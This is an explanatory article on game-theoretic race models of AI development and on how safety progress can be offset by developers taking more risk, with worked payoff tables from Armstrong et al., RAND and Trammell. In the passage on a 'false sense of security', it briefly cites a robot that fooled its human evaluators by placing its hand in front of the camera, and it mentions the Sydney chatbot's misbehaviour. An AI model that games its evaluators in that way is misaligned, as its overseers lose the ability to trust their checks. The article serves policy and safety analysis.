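# Race models of AI development and the offsetting of safety progress

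## What a race model is and what offsetting means

A race model of AI development is a mathematical game in which several developers compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology first, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A developer may be a research team, a company or a state. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out an early version for AI, and later papers have changed parts of it. The mathematics is older. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, builds on economists' models of patent races, which go back to 1979. Unlike the loser of a patent race, the loser of an AI race may suffer from the winner's mistakes as well as missing out on the prize.

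Suppose safety researchers find a way to align many AI systems, meaning to make them act according to human values, with little loss of performance. They explain the method to every company and government that could use it, yet several years later the systems on the market are just as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of technology competition, poses this puzzle and answers that competitors can respond to a gain in safety by building more capable but riskier systems. Whether they would do so, and how much of the gain they would offset, depends on what one assumes about the race.

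### The parts of a race

The prize is whatever a developer gains by finishing first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list its usual sources: patents or secrecy, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They concede that the prize may be small, since a follower can copy the leader's research and enter the market knowing more about it, and some scholars argue that late entry often pays better. If the prize is small, developers gain less from speed and have little reason to cut corners. The race may also have no finishing line, so that developers must keep working to stay ahead, but Askell and colleagues think their argument still holds if being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage.

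Safety work takes time and money. It includes testing a system during development, delaying a release until the evidence is good enough, and sometimes abandoning a project. Modellers usually reduce this to one number or one choice. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that plays "Safe" moves forward one step per round and pays a cost, while a company that plays "Unsafe" moves one and a half steps and raises its own chance of a setback at the end.

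That setback affects only a company that wins or ties for the win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster instead ruins every team equally, whichever team caused it. The difference matters because a developer that weighs only its own losses will ignore the risk that falls on others, which is the hazard externality. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they do not strip out their safety testing. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the losses their failures cause.

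A developer's best response is the choice that serves it best given what it expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reach one gradually. One team trims its precautions a little, the others trim theirs in response, and the cuts continue until no team can gain by cutting further, though none of them may like the result.

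Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reasoned this way in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy, which adds that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument rests on the premise that rivals would not pause too.

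In September several industry leaders called for a slowdown, but their proposals depended on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay a training run by at least six weeks, according to the Chinese news report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (InfoQ, 2026). So one-sided restraint does occur. A race model can account for it if, for example, the developer has a comfortable lead or is itself sufficiently afraid of the disaster.

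### A race with two developers

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race with four quantities. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that finishes first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of finishing first drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the shared harm from a riskier system.

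The RAND paper uses letters rather than numbers. Setting A = 10, B = 4, x = 0.2 and c = 1 gives the following payoffs, with Developer 1's first in each cell.

| | Developer 2: baseline | Developer 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1: baseline** | 7, 7 | 4.2, 7.8 |
| **Developer 1: accelerated** | 7.8, 4.2 | 6, 6 |

If both developers hold to the baseline, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A developer that accelerates alone expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 7.8. If its rival is already accelerating, it expects 6 by accelerating too and 5.2 by holding back. Each developer therefore does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to accelerate and get 6, although both would prefer 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises in this model whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Here the left side is 1.8 and c is 1.

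Now let c be 3. Accelerating alone yields 5.8, less than the 7 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration, which yields 4 each, also remains an equilibrium, since a developer that held back alone would get 2.2. No value of c can remove this second equilibrium, because once one developer accelerates, both lose c whatever the other does. This is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one.

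In the same example, a safety improvement can leave both developers worse off. Suppose c starts at 3 and both developers are holding to the baseline. Engineers then find a way to make accelerated development less dangerous, and c falls to 1. Each developer now gains by accelerating, so both do, and both drop from 7 to 6. If both had been accelerating from the start, the same discovery would have raised each of them from 4 to 6 without changing their behaviour. Even in this small model, the value of the discovery depends on how much the developers were holding back beforehand.

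### Direct effect and offset

Safety progress, in what follows, means any change from outside that makes safe development cheaper or makes a given way of developing less dangerous. Its effect on risk has two parts:

total change in risk = direct effect + (effect of behaviour on risk × change in behaviour)

The direct effect of safety progress is the change that would follow if every developer went on behaving as before. The second part of the effect comes from how developers respond. It is called offsetting, or risk compensation, when they take fewer precautions, go faster or build more capable systems.

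The idea of offsetting comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the seat belts and other safety devices that US regulators required encouraged more reckless driving, because they reduced the harm a driver could expect from a crash. He found no overall fall in deaths. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did.

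The economists Lave and Weber had raised the possibility in 1970, but Peltzman made the full argument, and economists began to speak of the "Peltzman effect". The response need not cancel the whole benefit to count as a Peltzman effect. In a later interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" but maintained that his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases, not the theory.

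To put a size on it, compare three levels of risk: the old risk, the risk after the safety progress if behaviour had stayed the same, and the new risk once developers have adjusted. The offset share is the fraction of the direct effect that the adjustment uses up:

offset share = (new risk − risk at unchanged behaviour) / (old risk − risk at unchanged behaviour)

If developers work at a speed of 10 and each unit of speed adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, the risk is 20%. If safety progress then halves the danger of each unit, the risk would be 10% at the same speed. The actual risk depends on how much the developers speed up.

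| | New speed | Direct effect | Effect of extra speed | New risk | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial offset | 14 | −10 points | +4 points | 14% | 0.4 |
| Full offset | 20 | −10 points | +10 points | 20% | 1 |
| More than full offset (backfiring) | 25 | −10 points | +15 points | 25% | 1.5 |

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, used an equivalent measure for road safety. He wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if behaviour stayed the same, so his f is the negative of the offset share. In one experiment, better acceleration gave drivers crossing in front of an oncoming car an extra 0.50 seconds of margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it, an offset share of 0.74. The share can also be negative. For example, if fastening a seat belt reminds a driver that crashes happen, the driver may become more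 careful, and the belt will then improve safety more than engineers expected. Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it implies a reason for the change in behaviour when only the change itself has been observed.

The offset share is undefined when the direct effect is zero, as in the two-developer race that began with both sides at the baseline. The discovery made acceleration safer, but neither developer was accelerating yet. The offset share also depends on when it is measured. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* points out that developers usually respond to safety work only after a delay, during which the risk is lower, so an early measurement may miss most of the offset.

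A large offset share does not necessarily mean waste. Economists have long argued that a driver who uses better brakes to arrive sooner has gained time. This argument is weaker in a race, because when both developers in the payoff table accelerate, each still has an even chance of finishing first, and the only change is that both now incur c.

### Three forms of safety progress

"Safety became easier" can mean at least three things, and developers may respond to each in a different way.

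Safety progress may reduce how much precautions slow a developer down. A test that used to delay a release by three months might delay it by only three weeks. This lowers the safety tax, the speed or performance that a developer gives up to build a safe system rather than an unsafe one. In the two-developer game, it would appear as a higher x, since the careful developer now has a better chance of finishing first. In the table as printed, with c = 1, raising x from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the payoff from accelerating alone from 7.8 to 6.6. That is less than the 7 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium too, so the developers still have to coordinate on restraint. And where safety is a matter of degree, a developer may keep its precautions as they were and use the saved weeks to go faster.

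Reckless development may also become less dangerous, for example through better methods of containing a badly tested system. This is the fall in c from 3 to 1, and it encourages haste by reducing the penalty while leaving the reward unchanged. Both kinds of progress would look like good news in a laboratory, but in this small game the second destroys the safe equilibrium that the first creates.

Developers may also receive a fixed amount of safety that they don't have to supply themselves. For example, outside researchers might publish a monitoring tool that adds the same protection to every system, whatever precautions its developer has taken. The two-developer game cannot show this case separately, because it assigns no loss from risk to baseline development, so added protection has nothing to reduce. Showing it requires a model in which developers choose how much safety to supply.

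Free safety work can also lead to crowding out, in which developers spend less on safety because others supply it. Suppose a company had planned 10 units of safety work and outsiders contribute 4. If the company cuts its own work to 6, the total is still 10 and the risk is unchanged, even though the company is building the same system at the same speed. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes this from risk compensation proper, in which the company responds to the extra safety by building something more capable. Both responses require the company to make its decision after the outsiders contribute. If it has already fixed its plans when the outsiders add their 4 units, the total is 14 and the risk falls by the full amount.

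To distinguish the two responses, one has to look at safety spending and capabilities separately, not just at total risk. The distinction also affects which safety work is worth doing. To avoid crowding out, an outside researcher should work on what developers are neglecting, which may well be the very capable systems that nobody will deploy for years. But making those systems safer removes a reason for holding them back, so to limit risk compensation, the essay advises working on the moderately capable systems that developers were going to release anyway.

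## One developer with no rivals

Offsetting can happen without a race, because a developer with no competitors still chooses how capable a system to build and may choose a more capable one once such systems become safer. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, makes AI systems more reliable. In *Notes on risk compensation* (May 2024), Philip Trammell suggests that this may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

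His model has a single developer. People outside it first do some amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which represents how capable its system is and how widely the system is deployed. The developer does no safety work of its own, so crowding out cannot occur, and any offsetting has to come from a higher C.

### The developer's choice

The system either causes a catastrophe as soon as the developer deploys it or turns out to be safe. Trammell assumes that the probability of survival is

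P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Survival is certain at C = 0, which need not mean having no AI at all: it is the highest level of capability that carries no risk of catastrophe. As C rises survival becomes less likely, but the fall is slower when S is large. When C equals S, the probability of survival is 37%.

The developer's utility is 0 in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. Trammell measures capability by what it is worth to the developer, so one more unit of C is whatever increase adds one unit of utility. The constant k is the value of life at C = 0 compared with a catastrophe. If k is positive, the developer would rather go without the risky system than suffer the catastrophe, which Trammell takes to be the usual case. If k is zero it thinks the two equally bad, and if k is negative it thinks going without is worse. Its expected utility is therefore

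exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

More capability raises the second factor and lowers the first. To find the best C, differentiate with respect to C and set the result to zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be, which gives

C = S − k

If S is less than k, this number is negative and the developer stays at C = 0. Otherwise, substituting the choice into the formula for survival gives

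P = exp(−1 + k/S)

With k = 1, the results are as follows.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Survival | Developer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.1 |

When safety work increases tenfold, survival goes from certain to less likely than not. Still more safety work would lower the probability further, towards 37%. The developer's expected utility rises in every row, so it hasn't made a mistake. It gives up some safety for a great deal more capability. Anyone who cares mainly about survival, as Trammell assumes his readers do, would prefer the first row.

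The sign of k determines how much of the direct effect the developer offsets. The next table shows what happens when S rises from 2 to 4.

| k | Change in C | Survival before | Survival if C had not changed | Survival after | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 to 5 | 22% | 47% | 29% | 0.7 |
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 37% | 61% | 37% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 61% | 78% | 47% | 1.8 |

The developer stops adding capability when the proportional gain in utility from one more unit, 1/(C + k), equals the proportional loss in its chance of survival, 1/S. If S doubles, C + k must double too. With k = 0, C itself doubles, so the ratio C/S and the risk stay the same. With k = 1, if C + 1 goes from 2 to 4, C triples while S only doubles, so the risk rises. This happens because a developer with a good life to lose starts out cautious and so has more caution to give up as safety improves. With k = −1, C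 less than doubles, so the risk falls.

### Safety work as a subsidy on capability

Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who divides a budget between carrots and potatoes. A government that wants people to eat more carrots pays for better carrot farming, and carrots become cheaper. The shopper will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number, depending on how readily they substitute one vegetable for the other.

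In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes, since the developer can have more of one only by giving up some of the other. Doubling S lets the developer have twice as much capability at any given level of survival. This is like the improvement in carrot farming, so a government that wants more capability should fund increases in S.

With k = 0, the developer's expected utility is P × C, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas utility function. A buyer with this function spends a fixed share of the budget on each good, so a fall in the price of one good doesn't change how much they buy of the other. With k above 0, expected utility is P × C + k × P, so survival has value even without any capability. The developer then buys no capability while its price is high, and gives up some survival to buy more capability as the price falls.

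The exponential formula is convenient, but the result can hold without it. One reader of the essay pointed out that some useful applications of AI pose no threat of catastrophe, so survival ought to stay at 100% over some range. Trammell replied that C = 0 can mark the end of that range. The result can still hold if survival begins to fall only very gradually from there. For example, if P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, the developer chooses C = √(S/3), and survival is two thirds for any S.

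He also gives a more general reason to expect something like a subsidy. Survival is certain at C = 0, so safety work cannot improve it there, but it does improve survival at higher C. Its benefit must therefore grow with capability over at least part of the range. Other survival formulas can still produce a smaller offset, particularly if most of the benefit comes at modest capability.

### When capability has an upper limit

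These results rely heavily on the assumption that the gains from capability never run out. However much safety work there is, the developer can always find something more valuable and more dangerous to build. Trammell calls this unrealistic, because more capable systems also cost more, and at some point the extra cost would exceed the benefit even if there were no danger. (A later model with several developers calls this point the performance boundary.)

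The simplest correction is to put a ceiling on C. Here it is set at 3, with k = 1 as before.

| Safety work (S) | Survival with no ceiling | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival with a ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Between S = 1 and S = 4, the developer responds to each unit of safety work with a unit of capability. At S = 4 it reaches the capability ceiling, so further safety work reduces the risk without being offset. Survival plotted against S forms a U. Survival recovers slowly, not getting back to 61% until S = 6 and never quite returning to 100%. A higher ceiling makes the U deeper and delays the upturn, which begins where S equals the ceiling plus k.

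Trammell uses aircraft as an example. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore made crashes more common by making flight worthwhile. Once flying was widespread, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of a crash per flight. Airlines had little to gain by becoming less safe, since flying recklessly would only make tickets slightly cheaper and save passengers the few minutes spent on the safety video. Because the example switches from the number of crashes to the risk per flight, it illustrates the U but doesn't quite demonstrate it.

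Heroin may be on the downward side of its own U. Trammell reasons that far fewer people use it than alcohol because it is so much more dangerous, even though it is apparently more enjoyable. If it became as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular and eventually kill more people than alcohol does. Offsetting can also be large in stock-car racing, because driving slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. Trammell expects that this partly explains why offsetting appears larger in arms races than with a single developer.

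He acknowledges that an abrupt ceiling has an odd consequence, since the developer matches safety work one for one until it reaches the ceiling and then suddenly stops responding. More plausibly, the value of extra capability would taper off, and the developer would always stay a little below the maximum. Making aircraft 1% safer might make pilots very slightly more careless, but not 1% more careless.

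### Whether the argument proves too much

Some AI safety researchers object that this sort of reasoning would also apply to many other fields, where engineers reduced accidents despite giving little thought to risk compensation. If safety work usually backfired, most past safety engineering would have done harm, which seems plainly false.

Trammell concedes much of this. He thinks it is a serious possibility that safety efforts are more than fully offset, but he expects the offset to usually be partial, because people who measure the results of safety efforts generally find some improvement. In his model, safety efforts backfire only if life without the product is better than a catastrophe and users are getting much less from the product than they would if safety were no concern. The second condition often fails. But he doesn't accept that risk compensation is merely theoretical, since drivers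 would obviously take more care if seat belts were banned and steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

The objection is therefore strong against the version with unlimited gains but weaker against the version with a ceiling. In the version with a ceiling, safety engineering works well for established products but may backfire for products that people avoid because they are dangerous.

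Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) face the same objection to a related argument in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so refusing is kinder. Similarly, if an AI system is bound to fail eventually, a safety measure that postpones the first failure until the system is more powerful makes that failure worse. They say this argument does not count against sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because neither obviously makes later failures more harmful. They add that checklists may have led to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but that most people think mass air travel is worth it.

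Cappelen and colleagues' argument depends on failure being certain, which Trammell does not assume. If safety work can make failure unlikely at any level of capability, it may be worth doing. They doubt that AI safety can ever become that good, since every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices.

For AI, then, the extent to which safety work is offset depends largely on how much developers are holding back. A commenter on Trammell's essay argued that they were not holding back and perhaps never would, and that the world might go "approximately full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". In that case, developers would have no caution to relax, and safety work would simply be good. The commenter also thought that even if developers did become cautious, the main danger would come from whichever one most underestimated the risk, and that much technical safety work helps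 people agree on how large the risk is.

Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time. He guessed that this might change once developers could build systems that would bring utopia if they worked but carried a large risk of disaster. In the model, such a breakthrough raises the ceiling. With k = 1 and S = 10, the chance of survival is 74% when the ceiling is 3. If the ceiling rises to 9, the developer goes straight to it and the chance of survival drops to 41%. After that, a little more safety work would again tempt the developer to go further if the ceiling allowed it. Trammell left open whether the effect is large for AI, and the training run that Anthropic delayed in November 2026 is only one sign of restraint.

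### Mistaken beliefs about safety

So far the developer has known exactly how dangerous its system is. Suppose instead that it believes S is twice its true value, and so chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, the chance of survival is 22%, compared with 61% for a developer that judges the risk correctly. With S = 4, it is 17%, compared with 47%. The mistake makes the world much more dangerous, but it doesn't change whether more safety work raises or lowers the chance of survival. In this example, more safety work lowers it in both cases.

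If a developer misjudges how much additional safety work achieves, that work can raise or lower the chance of survival. Suppose k = 0 and S doubles from 1 to 2, which halves the danger of each unit of capability. A developer that understands this doubles C, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. If it thinks the danger has fallen to a quarter, it quadruples C and the chance of survival drops to 14%. If it thinks the danger has fallen by only about 30%, the chance of survival rises to 49%.

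Another commenter thought that AI developers and outside safety researchers want mostly the same things and differ mainly in how much risk they see. Trammell suspected that their preferences also differ, such as in how much weight they give to the distant future, but he accepted that differences in belief might matter more. The logic of the model is unaffected if one side thinks every risk is larger by the same proportion, but it changes if the two sides disagree about how much good the next piece of safety work will do.

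Developers could overrate that work in several ways. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the general problem a false sense of security. They cite a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that human evaluators thought it had succeeded. A method may also work well on present systems and fail on more capable ones. For this reason, they suggest it may have been fortunate that Microsoft did not do more to correct its Bing chatbot, Sydney. The chatbot's visible misbehaviour alerted many people to the difficulty of alignment without doing much harm, whereas a quick repair might have reassured them about future systems too.

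The essay *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) extends this worry to safety work that succeeds. Company leaders and policymakers can understand some safety problems and are unlikely to allow deployment while those remain unsolved. Other problems are too obscure for them to notice. Solving the obvious problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the rest, so the essay concludes that such work has low or negative value for reducing existential risk. This assumes that leaders would wait for solutions to the problems they can see. If they would deploy anyway, solving those problems does not bring deployment forward.

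### Safety work that developers offset least

The advice to work on moderately capable systems follows from the price analogy. A developer with k = 1 and S = 4 chooses C = 3 and has a 47% chance of survival. If researchers double S, every unit of capability becomes half as dangerous, so the developer moves to C = 7 and survival falls to 42%. If they instead halve the danger of only the first three units, a fourth unit is no more attractive than before, so the developer stays at C = 3 and survival rises to 69%. Doubling S would also raise survival to 69% if the developer stayed at C = 3, but it makes more capable systems safer too, which leads the developer to build them.

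Trammell also favours work that developers will be slow to respond to. If S goes from 2 to 4 with k = 1, survival is 78% while the developer keeps C at 1, and falls to 47% once the developer raises C to 3. Because catastrophe in this model can happen only at deployment, the delay protects only the systems that the developer releases before it responds.

When safety work acts as a subsidy on capability, Trammell would rather direct it to developers with a low k, who have less caution to give up. He tentatively suggests that if life without AI is better in the United States than in China because the United States is richer, making American-style systems safer may cause more offsetting than making Chinese-style ones safer. For work that mainly benefits moderately capable systems, he prefers developers with a high k, who will more readily choose extra survival when it requires giving up less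 capability.

It would also help if developers underestimated what the safety work had achieved. In the extreme case, researchers would make systems safer in secret, but this is seldom practical because a new method usually has no effect until a developer knows about it and uses it.

Some ways of reducing risk avoid the subsidy. A government could combine safety work with a legal limit on capability. Like the ceiling in the earlier table, this would raise survival at S = 10 from 41% to 74%. A developer could also choose a lower C if evaluations showed that its system was more dangerous than it thought. Trammell warns that such measures might backfire too, though for different reasons.

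### The dangerous valley

The developer in Trammell's model gains from safety work even when the chance of survival falls, but other people may not. Suppose they benefit from capability as much as the developer does but have more to lose, so that their k is 10 while the developer's is 1. With no ceiling on C, their expected utility drops from 10 at S = 1 to about 6 at S = 4, and it does not return to 10 until S is about 17. The chance of survival never recovers, but by then there is enough capability to make up for the danger.

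Guest and colleagues had described a similar pattern in the decision whether to deploy a given system. If the system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer will withhold it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very well aligned, the developer deploys it and society is mostly safe. They call the range in between the "dangerous valley", where deployment is worth the risk to the developer but not to society.

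In a hypothetical example, a successful deployment is worth 10 to the developer and 10 to society as a whole, while in a catastrophe the developer loses 20 and society loses 190. The developer will deploy when the risk is below 33%, but society benefits only when it is below 5%, so the valley runs from 5% to 33%. If alignment researchers reduce the risk from 50% to 20%, the developer deploys a system that it would have kept back, and society faces a 20% risk where it had faced none. A further reduction to 10% is an improvement, because the developer would have deployed anyway. In this example, alignment work backfires only when it moves a system's risk from above 33% into the valley, and a large enough advance would bring the risk below 5%, where society benefits from deployment.

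A developer can enter the valley even if it judges the risk accurately, because it ignores the potential harm to others (the hazard externality). It can also enter by mistake if it overestimates its safeguards. Guest and colleagues extend the problem to regulators and anyone else who influences deployment. They also extend it to decisions about training, since a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous before its release. They still believe that alignment work can be very beneficial overall if institutions manage its side effects. They roughly rank four such side effects by expected harm and place the dangerous valley third, behind faster progress in capabilities and a false sense of security.

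Most of their remedies change who decides on deployment or how much the developer gains from it, rather than the technology itself. In the example, a licensing body that gave full weight to society's losses would block any deployment with a risk above 5%. A "windfall clause", under which developers give away profits above a very high threshold, would reduce the developer's gain from deploying. If it halved that gain from 10 to 5, the developer would deploy only when the risk was below 20%, and the valley would be narrower. Guest and colleagues also recommend restricting access to very large computing clusters and protecting the most dangerous models from theft, because a single developer willing to deploy is enough to put everyone in the valley.

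## Racing to the precipice: the original race model

A developer with no rivals loses only if it causes a disaster, but one with rivals can also lose by finishing behind them, so it may accept risks that it would otherwise refuse. Armstrong and colleagues built their model to find out what makes such a race more or less dangerous. They published it as a Future of Humanity Institute technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016.

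### The rules

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ and does not depend on the capabilities of the others. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

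Suppose one team has a capability of 1.6 and a safety level of 0.9, while another has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.3. Their scores are 0.7 and 0.9, so the less capable team wins, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI succeeds, the team's utility is 1 − e, where e is enmity and is the same for every team. If e = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e = 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

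Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest possible team can overtake a fully careful leader by dropping all precautions. If µ is 10, the capability gap between two teams will usually be too large for that.

All the teams choose their safety levels at once. The equilibrium depends on what they know about each other, and there are three cases.

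### Teams that know nobody's capability

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. This can happen because a team may know exactly what staff and computers it has without knowing how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. But the team might have won without the cut, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only made its AI more dangerous. This has an expected cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

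s = µ/(en)

or s = 1 if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

For example, with five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, s is 0.4. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005, which adds 0.002 to its expected payoff. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in five, so the expected loss is 0.01/5, or 0.002. With more teams, the gain would be the same, but the team would win less often, so the expected loss would be smaller. This is why s falls as n rises.

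### Teams that know only their own capability

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A team still wins if all the others are less capable, which happens with probability (x/µ)^(n−1).

To find the equilibrium, try a safety level proportional to capability, s = ax. A rival with one more unit of capability then has a score that is only 1 − a higher, because it spends the rest on safety. By cutting its safety by ε, a team can therefore overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − a) more capable than itself. This raises its chance of winning by

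ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − a)µ^(n−1)]

As before, winning is worth es more than losing, and the expected cost of the cut is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling leaves e(n − 1)s = (1 − a)x. Since s = ax, it follows that a = 1/(en − e + 1), and so

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams are the careful ones. A weak team expects to lose, so a cut in safety will seldom cost it anything.

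To get the total risk, average 1 − s over all the possible winners. If µ is less than en − e + 1, the risk is

1 − µn / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

and otherwise it is

(en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)µ^n]

### Teams that know everyone's capability

When all capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by going just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is indifferent when these are equal, which happens when

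s = Δ/e

If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. If the margin Δ is 0.3 and the enmity e is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The runner-up would have to drop its safety level to 0.3 to win, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff by losing (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake it.

Averaging over all possible margins gives a disaster risk of

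1 − µ/[e(n + 1)]

if µ is less than e. If µ is larger, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and one has to add (µ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n] to correct for them.

With e = 1 and µ = 2, the three cases give the following risks of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

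### Why knowing more raises the risk

The race is always safest when teams don't know their own capability. A team in this position has to allow for the possibility that it is strong and would win without cutting corners. If it learns that it is weak, it loses most of this reason for care. Teams that learn they are strong become more careful, but in the table's two-team case this couldn't improve safety, because both teams were already completely safe without that knowledge.

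Learning about rivals has a mixed effect on safety. The next table shows the winner's safety level for two pairs of teams, again with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| Capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

The leader of the strong pair is careful until it learns that a rival is just behind, while the leader of the weak pair takes risks until it learns that it is well ahead. Private information is therefore dangerous when every team is weak, and public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close. For large µ, public information is more dangerous because the chance of a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ, while the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^n.

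The order can reverse when enmity and µ are both low. Here are the risks for two teams with µ = 1.

| Enmity | Nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

With e = 0.1, the teams hardly mind losing. If capabilities are public, a margin of 0.1 is enough for the leader to be completely safe. Yet when they are private the risk is 39%, which is oddly high. This is because the weakest teams know they will almost never win, so they give up nearly all their precautions for even a tiny benefit. Slightly stronger teams then score only a little higher, and if one of them became more careful it would lose to many weaker, more reckless rivals. So it stays reckless too, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger team in turn. As e approaches 0, a team's safety level approaches its capability (up to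 the maximum of 1), and with µ = 1 the risk never falls below 33%.

For two teams at e = 0.5, private information is more dangerous than public information until µ reaches 5/3, after which public information is more dangerous. At e = 1, the two are equally dangerous when µ is 1 or less, and public information is more dangerous when µ is higher.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the harm from extra knowledge as an information hazard, a risk that comes from true information. They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about their capabilities when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it to themselves when either is higher. They also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) writes that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten a race, leaving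 no room for any safety method that causes delay, whereas openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good.

### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. With five teams and µ = 2, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20% when teams know nothing, from 67% to 44% when they know their own capabilities, and from 67% to 45% when they know everyone's. The paper suggests that nations and groups could reduce enmity by sharing technologies, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims.

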